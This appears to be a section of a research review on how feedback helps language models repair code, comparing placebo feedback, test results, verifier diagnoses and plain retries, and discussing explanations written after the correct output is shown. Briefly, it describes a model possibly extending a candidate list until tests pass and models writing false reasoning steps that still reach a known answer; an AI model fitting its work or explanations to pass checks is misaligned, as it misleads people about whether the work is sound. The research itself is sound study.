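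Showing a model its failing code clearly hurt its performance. It solved 25 cases from a fresh start that it missed when shown the failing code, and only 7 the other way round (p ≈ 0.002 after correction for multiple comparisons). Adding the failed tests made up the loss. Their content seems to have mattered, because the model solved 22 cases with them that it missed with the placebo, and missed only 7 that it solved with the placebo. But the model did no better with the failed tests than from a fresh start, since each condition led to 20 solutions that the other did not.

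The condition with the instruction and the failing code most resembles Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's loop, and it performed worst of the six. The instruction alone made no detectable difference, so the harm came from adding the code, either because of its content or because it roughly tripled the length of the prompt. İşcan suggests that a wrong program keeps the model's next attempts close to it, but the experiment did not test this directly. If output prediction works the same way, some of the small open models in the earlier experiment might have corrected more errors by starting again than by continuing the conversation.

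Counterexamples at first seemed to help most when a program was nearly right, but a follow-up trial did not clearly confirm this. In the 109 cases where the best earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests but not all of them, giving the model the code with its failed tests solved 10 more cases than a fresh start. In the 159 cases where it had passed none, this solved 8 fewer. Because this pattern came from sorting the data afterwards, İşcan ran a new trial on 69 of the nearly right programs. The code with its failed tests solved 6 more cases than a fresh start, which could easily be chance, and one more than the placebo. Showing the model what its program had returned next to the expected result also solved just one more case than the placebo.

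The evidence that content matters therefore rests mainly on the 290 original cases. In a separate sample of 60, placebo feedback led to two more solved cases than the real tests did. A firmer, practical conclusion is that for models of this size, on tasks they have repeatedly failed, counterexamples can undo the harm from showing the failing code, but discarding that code works just as well.

### Why the next placebo study found no effect

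A month later, İşcan (2026) reported a second placebo experiment in *Form, Not Content?*, and this time the placebo did better. The experiment used 40 difficult tasks and a model with 1.5 billion parameters, again with four attempts per task.

The feedback was less direct than in June. In one half of the experiment, software called a controller wrote the prompts, using patterns it had learned from earlier failures to choose among six kinds of repair prompt. The other half put similar information into the model through an adapter, a small set of extra weights. İşcan trained the adapter on 1,964 examples, each pairing a task and a failing program with the program's errors, and trained the placebo adapter on the same examples with the errors shuffled and paired with the wrong tasks.

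| Method | Condition | Tasks solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Placebo with the same layout and no error content | 12 |
| Prompt | Learned error content | 10 |
| Prompt | Error facts from a different task | 8 |
| Prompt | The same controller without further learning | 7 |
| Adapter | Placebo with shuffled errors | 10 |
| Adapter | Genuine errors | 8 |
| Adapter | No adapter | 8 |

İşcan concludes that the experiment did not confirm any advantage of error content over form, but warns that this does not prove the two are equally good.

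The two experiments conflict less than these results suggest. In June, real test results beat the placebo by 15 cases out of 290, or 5.2 percentage points. An effect of that size would amount to about two tasks out of 40, but the July experiment required a difference of five tasks to attribute an effect to a prompt's content. The July comparison between error content and the placebo also depended on only six tasks that one condition solved and the other did not. Error content solved two of them, which is compatible with a true success rate on such tasks of 4% to 78%, a range that includes the June rate of 76%.

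They also tested different kinds of content. In June, the model saw the exact tests that the current program had failed. In July, the controller decided what to show, and in 47 of its 160 rounds it chose the action labelled "blind", so the condition meant to contain error content may have included little or none in those rounds. The adapter was even further removed from the current program's errors, because it had to apply lessons from old failures to new tasks. It learned its training examples almost perfectly but solved no more tasks than the unmodified model.

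So the July result is weak evidence against showing a model a concrete counterexample. It is some evidence that a small model can't learn general lessons about its errors from a few thousand examples, but the experiment used only one adapter design and scored programs only on the visible tests.

### Compiler messages, tests and advice

Larger models get more out of test results. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models up to ten rounds of feedback on 1,140 Python tasks and varied what the feedback contained. The feedback always included compiler messages, which report errors such as bad syntax. The study combined these with results from some or all of the tests, and with comments that GPT-4o wrote in the role of a novice or an expert. The novice comments mostly put the other feedback into words. The expert comments compared the program with a correct solution and described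 what needed to change.

A task scores 1 if the first attempt is right, 1/2 if the second is, 1/3 if the third is, and so on. The table below gives the average score as a percentage.

| Feedback besides compiler messages | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Novice comments | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Some tests | 52.1 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 43.4 |
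| All tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 43.6 |
| All tests and novice comments | 56.4 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 48.0 |
| Expert comments | 63.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 58.6 |
| All tests and expert comments | 64.8 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 58.8 |

The scores with compiler messages, in the first row, are identical to those for a single attempt without feedback, presumably because nearly all the programs compiled and there was nothing to report. Feedback from a novice who had only those messages to work from did not help either.

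Tests helped three of these models considerably, but DeepSeek-Coder gained only two points from a full set. Adding novice comments to the test results raised its score by another 4.4 points, but raised GPT-4's by only 0.3. Some models may need test results in plain language before they can use them, although the gain could also have come from insights that GPT-4o added while simulating the novice.

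Expert comments made the largest difference, and once a model had them, the tests added little. The gap is wider when the score ignores how quickly a model reaches a solution. GPT-4 solved 46.0% of the tasks at the first attempt. Within ten rounds, it solved 70.5% when it had all the tests and 92.5% when it had expert comments instead, so it corrected about 45% of its failures with tests and 86% with expert comments. Weaker models corrected a smaller share of their failures with the same kind of advice, 74% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 43% for CodeLlama 7B.

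GPT-4o, acting as the expert, saw the correct solution, which few real reviewers do. Han and colleagues checked that its comments did not leak the solution's code, but a comment can describe a change precisely without quoting any code. The scores measure how well a model carries out good advice, not whether it could have explained the fault afterwards. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a current model would start with fewer failures, so the size of the gains may not carry over.

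### Diagnosis or counterexample?

More recent evidence comes from ARBITER, the verifier that found the bug with the required minimum of 0. Deng and colleagues trained this 35-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to programming contest problems without seeing the official tests or a correct solution. It can write and run its own tests. It then returns a verdict and a written diagnosis. For a suspected failure that some input would expose, it also returns a generator, a short program that prints such an input.

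The researchers ran a loop of up to eight revisions on problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad to find out which of these helps a model repair its programs. They showed the solver the verdict with the diagnosis, with the generator's source code, or with both. Another condition provided only the previous program, and a fifth provided the official judge's verdict and partial score. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the twelve hardest problems, first for a single submission to the official judge and then for the best of up to eight.

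| Feedback to the solver | Qwen3.6-35B, one submission | Qwen3.6-35B, best of eight | GPT-OSS-120B, one submission | GPT-OSS-120B, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous program only | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 |
| Official verdict and score | 10.2 | 17.4 | 20.5 | 35.5 |
| ARBITER's verdict and generator | 6.4 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis | 12.3 | 20.1 | 32.8 | 39.1 |
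| All three from ARBITER | 11.0 | 19.3 | 30.4 | 38.3 |

The single-submission columns are a fair comparison only among the ARBITER conditions, which submit the first version ARBITER accepts, or the eighth revision if it accepts none. The official-judge condition submits its first revision instead.

The diagnosis led to higher scores than the generator in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered two solvers, three levels of difficulty and both ways of counting submissions. The two exceptions were GPT-OSS-120B's results on the easiest problems, where all the scores were above 93. Adding the generator to the diagnosis lowered the score in nine comparisons and raised it slightly in three.

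Missing generators cannot account for much of the difference if the published accuracy figures cover the same reviews as the generator figures. ARBITER included a generator in only 27.4% of the reviews for GPT-OSS-120B and 50.8% of those for Qwen3.6-35B, but it leaves the generator out when it accepts a program. The accuracy figures imply that it rejected about 30% of GPT-OSS-120B's programs and 54% of Qwen3.6-35B's. If the reviews are the same, at least nine in ten rejections came with a generator.

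The form of the evidence is a better explanation. The solver saw the source code of a generator, a program that would print an input, but not the input itself or the correct result. It had to work out both before it could learn anything from the failure. This is less information than a counterexample usually provides, and less than the small models were given in June. The written diagnoses, however, often included a counterexample in words. One explained that a program printed "0 0 0" instead of "2 0 0" because it updated a record before reading the old value, and told the solver to swap the two steps. A generator adds little to a message like that. The comparison therefore supports written diagnoses, but it doesn't show that counterexamples are useless.

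Three competitive programmers checked 400 of the diagnoses and found 83% of them correct. Of the 163 correct ones that identified a bug, 82% pointed to the code responsible and 54% also stated what the code should do instead. In many cases, then, ARBITER's diagnosis already contained the reasoning needed for the repair.

The counterexamples had a different use. Prose explanations are hard to check automatically, but a verifier can easily run a counterexample to test its own diagnosis before passing the diagnosis on. When a diagnosis came with a counterexample, the counterexample broke the program in 71.6% of cases if the diagnosis was correct, and in 10.3% if it was wrong or too vague to help.

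The experiment did not include a condition where ARBITER gave only its verdict, and the official judge is an imperfect substitute because it also reports a partial score. With only twelve problems, differences of a point or two in the table mean little. The advantage of the diagnosis over the generator on these problems is larger, between 3.3 and 6.7 points, and appears with both solvers.

### Which information does the work?

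For program repair, the most useful feedback identifies the fault and says what the code should do instead. Counterexamples are the next most useful, but their value depends on the model. GPT-4 could often repair code using a failed test, but the smallest models mostly could not, and starting over worked as well for them as any verifier feedback. Model size may not be the only reason for this difference, since İşcan selected tasks that the models had already failed eight times, while Han and colleagues used a whole benchmark.

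The source of a diagnosis matters as much as its form. The expert in ConvCodeWorld had a correct solution to consult, and ARBITER had special training and could run the program. The novice had neither, and its feedback added almost nothing for GPT-4. A good diagnosis helps because it gives the solver the results of work it has not done. A successful repair is therefore poor evidence that the solver understands the fault, since a model can swap two steps just by following the verifier's feedback.

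This trade-off is sharper in output prediction. Telling the model only whether an open-ended output is correct gives it too little guidance, while giving it the correct output leaves it nothing to predict. A message identifying the first false step would show the model where its trace went wrong but still leave it to work out the rest. None of these experiments tested such messages on output prediction, so the case for them rests on what diagnoses achieved in program repair.

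## Gains from one round to the next

Studies of feedback loops usually plot accuracy against the number of rounds, and accuracy almost always rises. This is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the feedback, because an accurate verifier never sends back a correct answer, so accuracy can't fall between rounds. A better test is to compare these results with those of the same model making the same number of attempts without feedback.

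### Why the gains shrink

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give a formula for the curve. Let *A* again be the initial accuracy, and suppose that the recovery rate *r* and the harm rate *h* are the same at every revision. Then

accuracy after *t* revisions = *U* − (1 − *r* − *h*)ᵗ × (*U* − *A*), where *U* = *r* / (*r* + *h*).

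*U* is the level at which gains and losses balance. The formula closely matched the results when eight models revised their answers five times without feedback. With an accurate verifier, *h* is zero and *U* is 100%, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ × (1 − *A*). Under this formula, any model that sometimes corrects an error would eventually get everything right.

In most loops, accuracy levels off well below 100% because some errors are much harder to correct than others. For example, suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems at first, has a 50% chance of fixing each of another 20 in any later round, and can never fix the last 20. On average, its accuracy would rise to 70% after one round of feedback and 75% after two, approaching a limit of 80%.

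| Round | Expected total right | Newly right | Share of remaining errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | not applicable |
| 2 | 70 | 10 | 25% |
| 3 | 75 | 5 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 77.5 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 5 | 78.75 | 1.25 | 5.6% |

The gain halves every round because the model has fewer fixable problems left, and impossible ones make up a growing share of what remains. The model is no worse at using feedback in round 5 than in round 2. If every round corrected 25% of the remaining errors, the total would reach 87.3 by round 5.

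The same totals can arise without any feedback. Suppose the model always solves 40 of the problems, has an even chance of solving 40 others on each attempt, and never solves the last 20. On average, it solves 60 at the first attempt. If it then retries the failed problems, the expected totals after each further round are 70, 75, 77.5 and 78.75.

### Independent tries and tries with feedback

Two measures make the comparison with plain retrying precise. Pass@K is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in K independent attempts. Seq@K, which Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, introduced in October 2026, is the share it solves within K attempts when it sees its earlier attempts and receives feedback after each failure. For a single task,

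Pass@K = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

Seq@K = 1 − (1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × … × (1 − *q*ₖ)

Here *p* is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds, and *q*ₜ is the chance that attempt *t* succeeds after all earlier attempts have failed. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

The model has no feedback at its first attempt, so *q*₁ equals *p* and any difference between the two measures comes from later attempts. For example, if *p* is 20%, five independent attempts succeed at least once 67% of the time. If feedback raises the chance of success to 40% at each later attempt, Seq@5 is 90%. If seeing its own failures lowers the model's chance to 10%, Seq@5 is 48%, which is worse than independent attempts.

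Seq@K minus Pass@K therefore measures the combined value of the feedback and the record of failed attempts. It doesn't show which of the two helped, so İşcan's experiments needed a placebo. Equal numbers of attempts may also use different amounts of compute, because prompts get longer as the record grows.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) introduced the practice of comparing repair with independent attempts on an equal budget, because every repair uses computation that could have produced a new program. On 300 tasks from APPS, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 benefited more from varied starting programs than from repeated repairs to the same one. When it wrote ten programs and made one repair to each that failed, it solved 1.05 times as many tasks as it did with 20 independent programs. When it wrote two programs and tried up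 to ten repairs on each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 independent programs.

The quality of the diagnosis also limited repair. When Olausson and colleagues replaced GPT-4's explanations of its bugs with explanations by human programmers, its repair success rate rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. They judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80.

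### Program repair, round by round

Newer models still make most of their gains early. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at the short Python tasks in two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and showed them an error message after each failure. The table shows how many of HumanEval's 164 problems each model first solved in each round. The last two rows combine the models.

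| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 110 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 136 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 124 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 143 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3 32B | 144 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 142 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
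| All seven | 919 | 78 | 21 | 16 | 4 | 110 |
| Share of unsolved problems | 80% | 34% | 14% | 12% | 4% | |

The first two repairs account for 99 of the 119 later successes. The shares in the last row fall much as they do in the invented example, so a mixture of fixable and unfixable problems could explain most of the flattening. On MBPP, total gains were larger, from 16 to 30 percentage points. The first repair added between 10.9 and 23.0 points, and the fourth added at most 0.8.

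Some of these gains had little to do with reasoning about code. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, 17.1 points, but it started behind Llama 3.3 70B partly because the software that extracted its programs mishandled its reasoning text. In a small extra test on LiveCodeBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 problems at first and eight after repairs. Arimbur attributes the initial zero partly to the required input and output format. Across the HumanEval runs, models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names but only about 45% of errors where the program ran but returned the wrong result.

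In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) raised the repair limit to ten in a plain chat loop and in four existing tools for writing, testing or translating code. They ran each with Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the average increase in completed tasks relative to the previous step, not in percentage points.

| Tool and task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 |
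|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, writing code | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| The same, without tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

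Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs bring most of the achievable gain. The size of the first gain depends on the set-up, as two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter show. In one version, the first prompt included the tests the program had to pass. In the other, the model saw test results only after it had failed, and the first repair increased its successes almost tenfold. That round mostly supplied information the other version had from the start. The study did not test independent retries, so it shows when the gains arrived but not how much of them came from feedback.

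More rounds can help on harder problems. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models ten rounds on 32 LeetCode problems, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. They mainly measured the share of problems solved within *k* rounds, which is the same as Seq@K. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over many rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often levelled off after one or two. After a wrong answer, the reasoning models' next program passed more tests than the one before in 52–60% of cases, compared with 24–31% for the other two models.

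The overall gains are harder to interpret, because the 32 problems were the ones the same four models had failed most often in an earlier test of 450. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so the models would likely do better on a second try even without feedback. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 in Python in the earlier test, but solved 68.8% within ten rounds in a run used to choose the settings. The loop also used a much higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, so repeated attempts were more varied and had more chances to succeed.

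Two of the published cases show how such totals arise. On one problem, o4-mini's program tested a short list of candidate values to find the cheapest. The model added values to the list after each of two failed attempts, and the third version passed. Zhang and Kothari describe this as the model refining its reasoning, but a model that kept extending the list until the tests passed would have produced the same record. On another problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs in a row that were too slow, though each passed more than 99.5% of the tests. The feedback was only to make the algorithm faster, with no indication of which part was slow.

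### Does the ability to debug wear out?

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, interpret shrinking gains as a loss of ability. They tested 18 models on HumanEval and described the effectiveness of attempt *t* with an exponential curve,

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ × e^(−λ*t*),

where *E*₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness then halves every (ln 2)/λ attempts. The curve fitted 13 of the models very well, with an R² of at least 0.9. Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts.

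The invented example shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. The effectiveness figures appear to be shares of the problems still unsolved, which in the example are 60%, 25%, 16.7%, 10% and 5.6%. Fitting the same curve to these numbers gives a λ of about 0.69 and an R² of 0.98, which Adnan and Kuhn would class as excellent. By their measure, this model would lose 80% of its capability in just over two attempts, although its chance of fixing a fixable problem never changed. The first point on the curve records how often the model writes a correct program from scratch, so it doesn't measure debugging.

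Their experiment with fresh starts is more informative. Nine models again had six attempts each, but the researchers cleared the conversation partway through and had the model begin again from the original problem. They tried two restart times, and every model did better with at least one of them than without a restart. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%. Several other gains were only one to five problems, and two models did slightly worse with the earlier restart. Still, the larger gains suggest that some failures persisted because of what was already in the conversation, rather than because the problems were beyond the models.

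### How much does feedback add to retrying?

Feedback may not help small models. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters over eight attempts. Independent retries did best at the two smaller sizes and about as well as any other method at the largest. Real feedback beat a placebo by 0 to 2.6 percentage points, but no difference was statistically significant. The two smaller models did 6 to 7 points worse when shown the placebo and their own failed programs than with independent retries. This supports İşcan's June finding that failing code does harm, but not the finding that failed tests offset that harm.

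Larger models benefited more from repair in Arimbur's study, which also compared five rounds of repair with five independently generated programs on HumanEval. Independent programs did better for Llama 3.1 8B, at 79.9% against 76.8%. Repair did better for Llama 3.3 70B, at 93.3% against 90.9%, and for Llama 4 Scout, at 89.6% against 86.0%. Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% with both methods. The differences are only four to six problems, and the temperature was 0 for repair but 0.8 for the independent programs, so feedback may not explain all of them.

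Arimbur also reports that repair always used fewer tokens than independent generation. The comparison favours repair because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the independent condition produced five programs for every problem. Llama 3.3 70B used 112,000 tokens for repair and 231,000 for independent programs. If the independent condition had also stopped at the first success, and had needed about as many attempts as repair did, it would have used roughly 67,000 tokens.

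Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, separated the effect of retrying from the effect of feedback, using 13 open models that each acted as both student and teacher. A student had up to ten attempts at a problem. After each failure it saw its recent attempts, either alone or with comments from a teacher. On Codeforces programming problems, retrying without comments raised accuracy by 17.8 points on average. The gain was 23.8 points with the model's own comments and 35.1 points with comments from the best teacher for each student. Retrying alone therefore produced about half of the largest gain, though the 35.1 figure somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback because the researchers picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results.

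The choice of student mattered more than the choice of teacher. A student that did well on its first attempts did not necessarily use feedback well. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on Codeforces and two of the other three benchmarks, but Gemma generally gained more and finished ahead.

### When a verdict is enough

Yen and colleagues compared independent attempts with attempts made after one of two kinds of feedback. They used MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, which extend MBPP and HumanEval by asking for a second function that builds on the first. One kind of feedback was only a verdict that the program had failed the hidden tests. The other showed up to two failed tests with the expected and actual outputs. Each figure is the percentage of tasks solved within five attempts, averaged over three runs.

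| Benchmark | Model | Independent attempts | Verdict only | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 |
| MBPP Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 |
| MBPP Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 |
| MBPP Pro | Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 |
| HumanEval Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| HumanEval Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
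| HumanEval Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval Pro | Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

A bare verdict added 17 points for Sonnet 4.6 on MBPP Pro and 26 on HumanEval Pro. It added 8 to 10 points for Gemini 3 Flash, but at most 3.3 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.6 can work out why its code failed. The comparison supports the idea that GPT-5.2's high recovery rate in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's experiment was not due only to extra guesses.

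Seeing failed tests helped every model far more than a verdict did, but the tests may have revealed missing parts of the question as well as mistakes. Yen and colleagues had already removed 15 of the original 100 tasks because the tests called a function whose name was not in the prompt, and they warn that other defects may remain. Sonnet 4.6 failed almost two thirds of the HumanEval Pro tasks in five independent attempts, then solved nearly all of them once it could see failed tests, which is suspicious. If some prompts were still unclear about what the program had to do, part of the gain came from clarifying the task.

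Feedback also changed the gap between the best and worst models. On HumanEval Pro, the gap was 10.8 points with independent attempts and 51.7 when the models were shown failed tests. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complex instructions, it shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7 once the models were told which requirements they had missed. In a simulation that used ten HumanEval Pro tasks to select a model for a feedback loop, choosing the model with the best Seq@3 led to an average success rate of 96.8% on other tasks with feedback, compared with 70.8% when choosing by Pass@5.

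Yen and colleagues tested whether models that gain from extra samples also gain from feedback by comparing the improvement after the first attempt under Pass@5 and Seq@5. The correlation was −0.08 across 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark, none of which involved coding. They conclude that the two gains reflect different capabilities. The evidence is weak, because the 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31 and 11 of the pairings showed no gain from extra samples, which left little variation to compare. The coding scores support the conclusion better, since DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as Sonnet 4.6 with independent attempts but far worse with feedback.

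On a benchmark of specialist knowledge tasks, where graders check each answer against a list of requirements, Yen and colleagues measured the share of initially missed requirements that a model met in its best later attempt. This share was 36.5% with independent retries, 34.4% with verdicts, and 36.8% with criticism from a model that had not seen the requirements. It doubled to 73.8% when the critic had seen them. As with the expert comments in ConvCodeWorld, the most useful feedback came from a source that knew what a correct answer needed.

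Gains on this benchmark did not always shrink from round to round. Claude Opus 4.7 completed none of its 30 tasks at first, then reached totals of 5, 8, 14 and 15 over four revisions. Its largest gain came at the third revision, so stopping after two would have left it with 8 completed tasks instead of 15. Gemini 3 Flash made six of its seven gains at the first revision. The timing partly depends on the set-up. The two models had different critics, and Qwen3.6 Max made 20% of its gains at the first revision in one set-up and 57% in another.

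### Revisions that ignore the feedback

Some models fail to correct their errors because they resubmit the same program. In the coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of its previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Resubmission might also explain why Qwen3-Coder, from the same family, corrected almost none of its errors in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's experiment.

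Other revisions changed something without addressing the criticism. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that prompted them, on coding, instruction-following and specialist tasks. It judged that 22% addressed none of the feedback, 34% addressed some and 44% addressed all of it. A second Claude model labelled some of the same revisions and agreed on 80% of them. Revisions that addressed none of the feedback almost never succeeded. Those that addressed all of it could still fail by breaking a requirement the previous attempt had met, though this was less common in coding.

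On one of the defective tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash correctly identified why its code was failing but did not fix it. The task was to detect whether any of several bank accounts had fallen below zero, and the tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`. Sonnet 4.6 had also used a different name, but it renamed its function, left the logic unchanged and passed at the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash had called its function `below_zero`, and it submitted the same code twice more. At the fourth attempt it noticed the mismatch and attributed it to "a copy-paste error" in the problem, but it kept the old name, and its fifth program was identical to its first.

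## Explanations written after the correct output is shown

When a verifier's feedback includes the correct output, the model can copy it as its final answer, so a correct answer is no longer evidence that the model has corrected its reasoning. Counting correct answers would give a recovery rate near 100% for any model that can follow instructions, so only the explanation can be used to assess the model's reasoning.

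A correct output doesn't show that the explanation is sound. In the `rstrip` example, the false rule that each call removes one letter also gives the correct output, "xxxxaa", for `f("xxxxaaee")`. A model could even reach "xxxx" again in its trace and then write "xxxxaa" as its answer.

Such mismatches are common even when models find the answer themselves. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully and Iyer (2026) trained models only on valid solutions to synthetic grade-school maths problems, written in a format that lets a program check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid solution. More than half of those solutions passed every check on syntax and arithmetic and failed only because they connected the wrong quantities.

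### The argument that they are rationalisations

The argument that correct-output feedback produces only rationalisations goes like this:

1. The model has the output before it writes a word of the explanation, and everything it writes depends on the text in front of it, including that output.
2. Many explanations fit the output, but only some of them describe what the program does.
3. The request favours explanations that end at the output, and nothing in the loop favours the true ones among them.
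4. The model will therefore write whichever fitting explanation comes most easily.
5. It could do this whether or not it can follow the program, so the explanation is no evidence that it can.

Because the model sees the correct output first, it can write a false explanation that still ends in that output. This is easier for some programs than for others. Almost any explanation can end in True or False, but a false trace is unlikely to arrive at a particular list of twenty numbers unless the model includes a step that doesn't follow from the previous ones.

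The argument's weakest premise is that nothing favours a true explanation over an invented one. The program is still in the prompt, so if the model can work out what each line does, the true explanation is the easiest to write. The argument is strongest for programs the model cannot trace, which are also the ones where it most needs feedback.

Even if the argument succeeds in showing that an explanation written to fit an answer is weak evidence, the explanation can still be sound. For code, a person or a program can check each step against what happened when the program ran, regardless of how the model came to write it. This check doesn't show whether the model could have written the same explanation without the answer. Finding that out requires testing the model on something it has not seen.

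### How a known answer can help

A model can use the correct output to find where its reasoning went wrong. Suppose it predicted "xxxx" and then learns that the function returns "xxxxaa". The output still has the two "a"s, so the call that strips "a" must have removed nothing. The model can look for the reason and find that the text ended in "e" at that point. Comparing the two outputs leads the model to the faulty step, which the word "incorrect" would not have done. Each step of the new explanation also follows from the program, so the model could check the explanation without referring to the answer.

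How much the correct output helps depends on whether the model uses it to change its reasoning. Suppose 10% of a model's explanations are sound when it can't see the output. If it reasons as before and copies the output at the end, the proportion stays at 10%. If it instead rejects any reasoning that fails to reach the output, the proportion rises. The increase is smaller if flawed reasoning often reaches the right output by luck.

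| Question | Flawed explanations that reach the right output | Sound, if the model only copies the output | Sound, if it rejects reasoning that misses the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 5 of 90 | 10% | 67% |
| True or false | 45 of 90 | 10% | 18% |

A known output could be a powerful filter on open-ended questions, but it is a poor one on true-or-false questions because half of the flawed explanations pass. A real model may also do worse than either policy by altering one step so that a false explanation reaches the known output, which removes the contradiction that would have exposed the error.

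### Learning from explanations of known answers

The technique of generating reasoning from a known answer became widely known through Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". STaR trains a model on its own explanations:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to a right answer.
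3. For each question the model got wrong, they mark the right answer in the prompt and have the model write new reasoning.
4. They delete the hint, so that the reasoning reads as if the model had found the answer alone, and train the original model on everything they kept.
5. The newly trained model starts again from the first step.

Zelikman and colleagues call the third step "rationalization", without meaning it as a criticism. Without the step, the model would never learn from questions it could not already answer. They also put a version of the student argument in terms of probability, suggesting that conditioning on the answer may give the model a better space in which to search for explanations.

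The model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a five-choice test of everyday knowledge, the hinted explanations raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. They made little difference on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, where accuracy was 10.7% with them and 10.1% without, but only 0.5% of the training questions contributed a hinted explanation. Training with hints also raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32% in one pass through the steps.

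The test questions came without hints, so the model had learned something from these explanations that carried over to new cases. This is evidence that explanations of known answers can be useful, but weaker evidence that they were sound. The hints also gave the model more and harder questions to train on, and training can improve answers even when the reasoning is nonsense. When Puduppully and Iyer scrambled the words in 10% of the sentences in their training solutions, accuracy stayed close to normal, although none of the solutions the trained model wrote passed the checks.

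Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more varied answers instead of giving hints. This produced more right answers reached through wrong reasoning, and training on those gave worse models than using no hints at all. If that applies to feedback loops, showing a model the right answer might lead to better explanations than letting it retry until it finds it.

Zelikman and colleagues warn that the hinted method yields many poor explanations on yes-or-no questions, as the true-or-false row above suggests. They leave open how to filter these out. Even on CommonsenseQA, the trained model sometimes reached the right answer by saying that the answer must have the property in the question and that its choice has that property. An equivalent explanation for code would be that a function returns False because the text is not an acronym.

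*Dr. Boot* (van der Vleuten, 2023) uses a similar method for programs, but without the explanation. The model attempted programming tasks and repaired its failures, and if none of its attempts or repairs succeeded, it was trained on the known correct program. Training on repairs improved the model's first attempts, but asking it to repair programs at test time was probably no better than having it write the same number of new ones.

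### Measuring the influence of the answer

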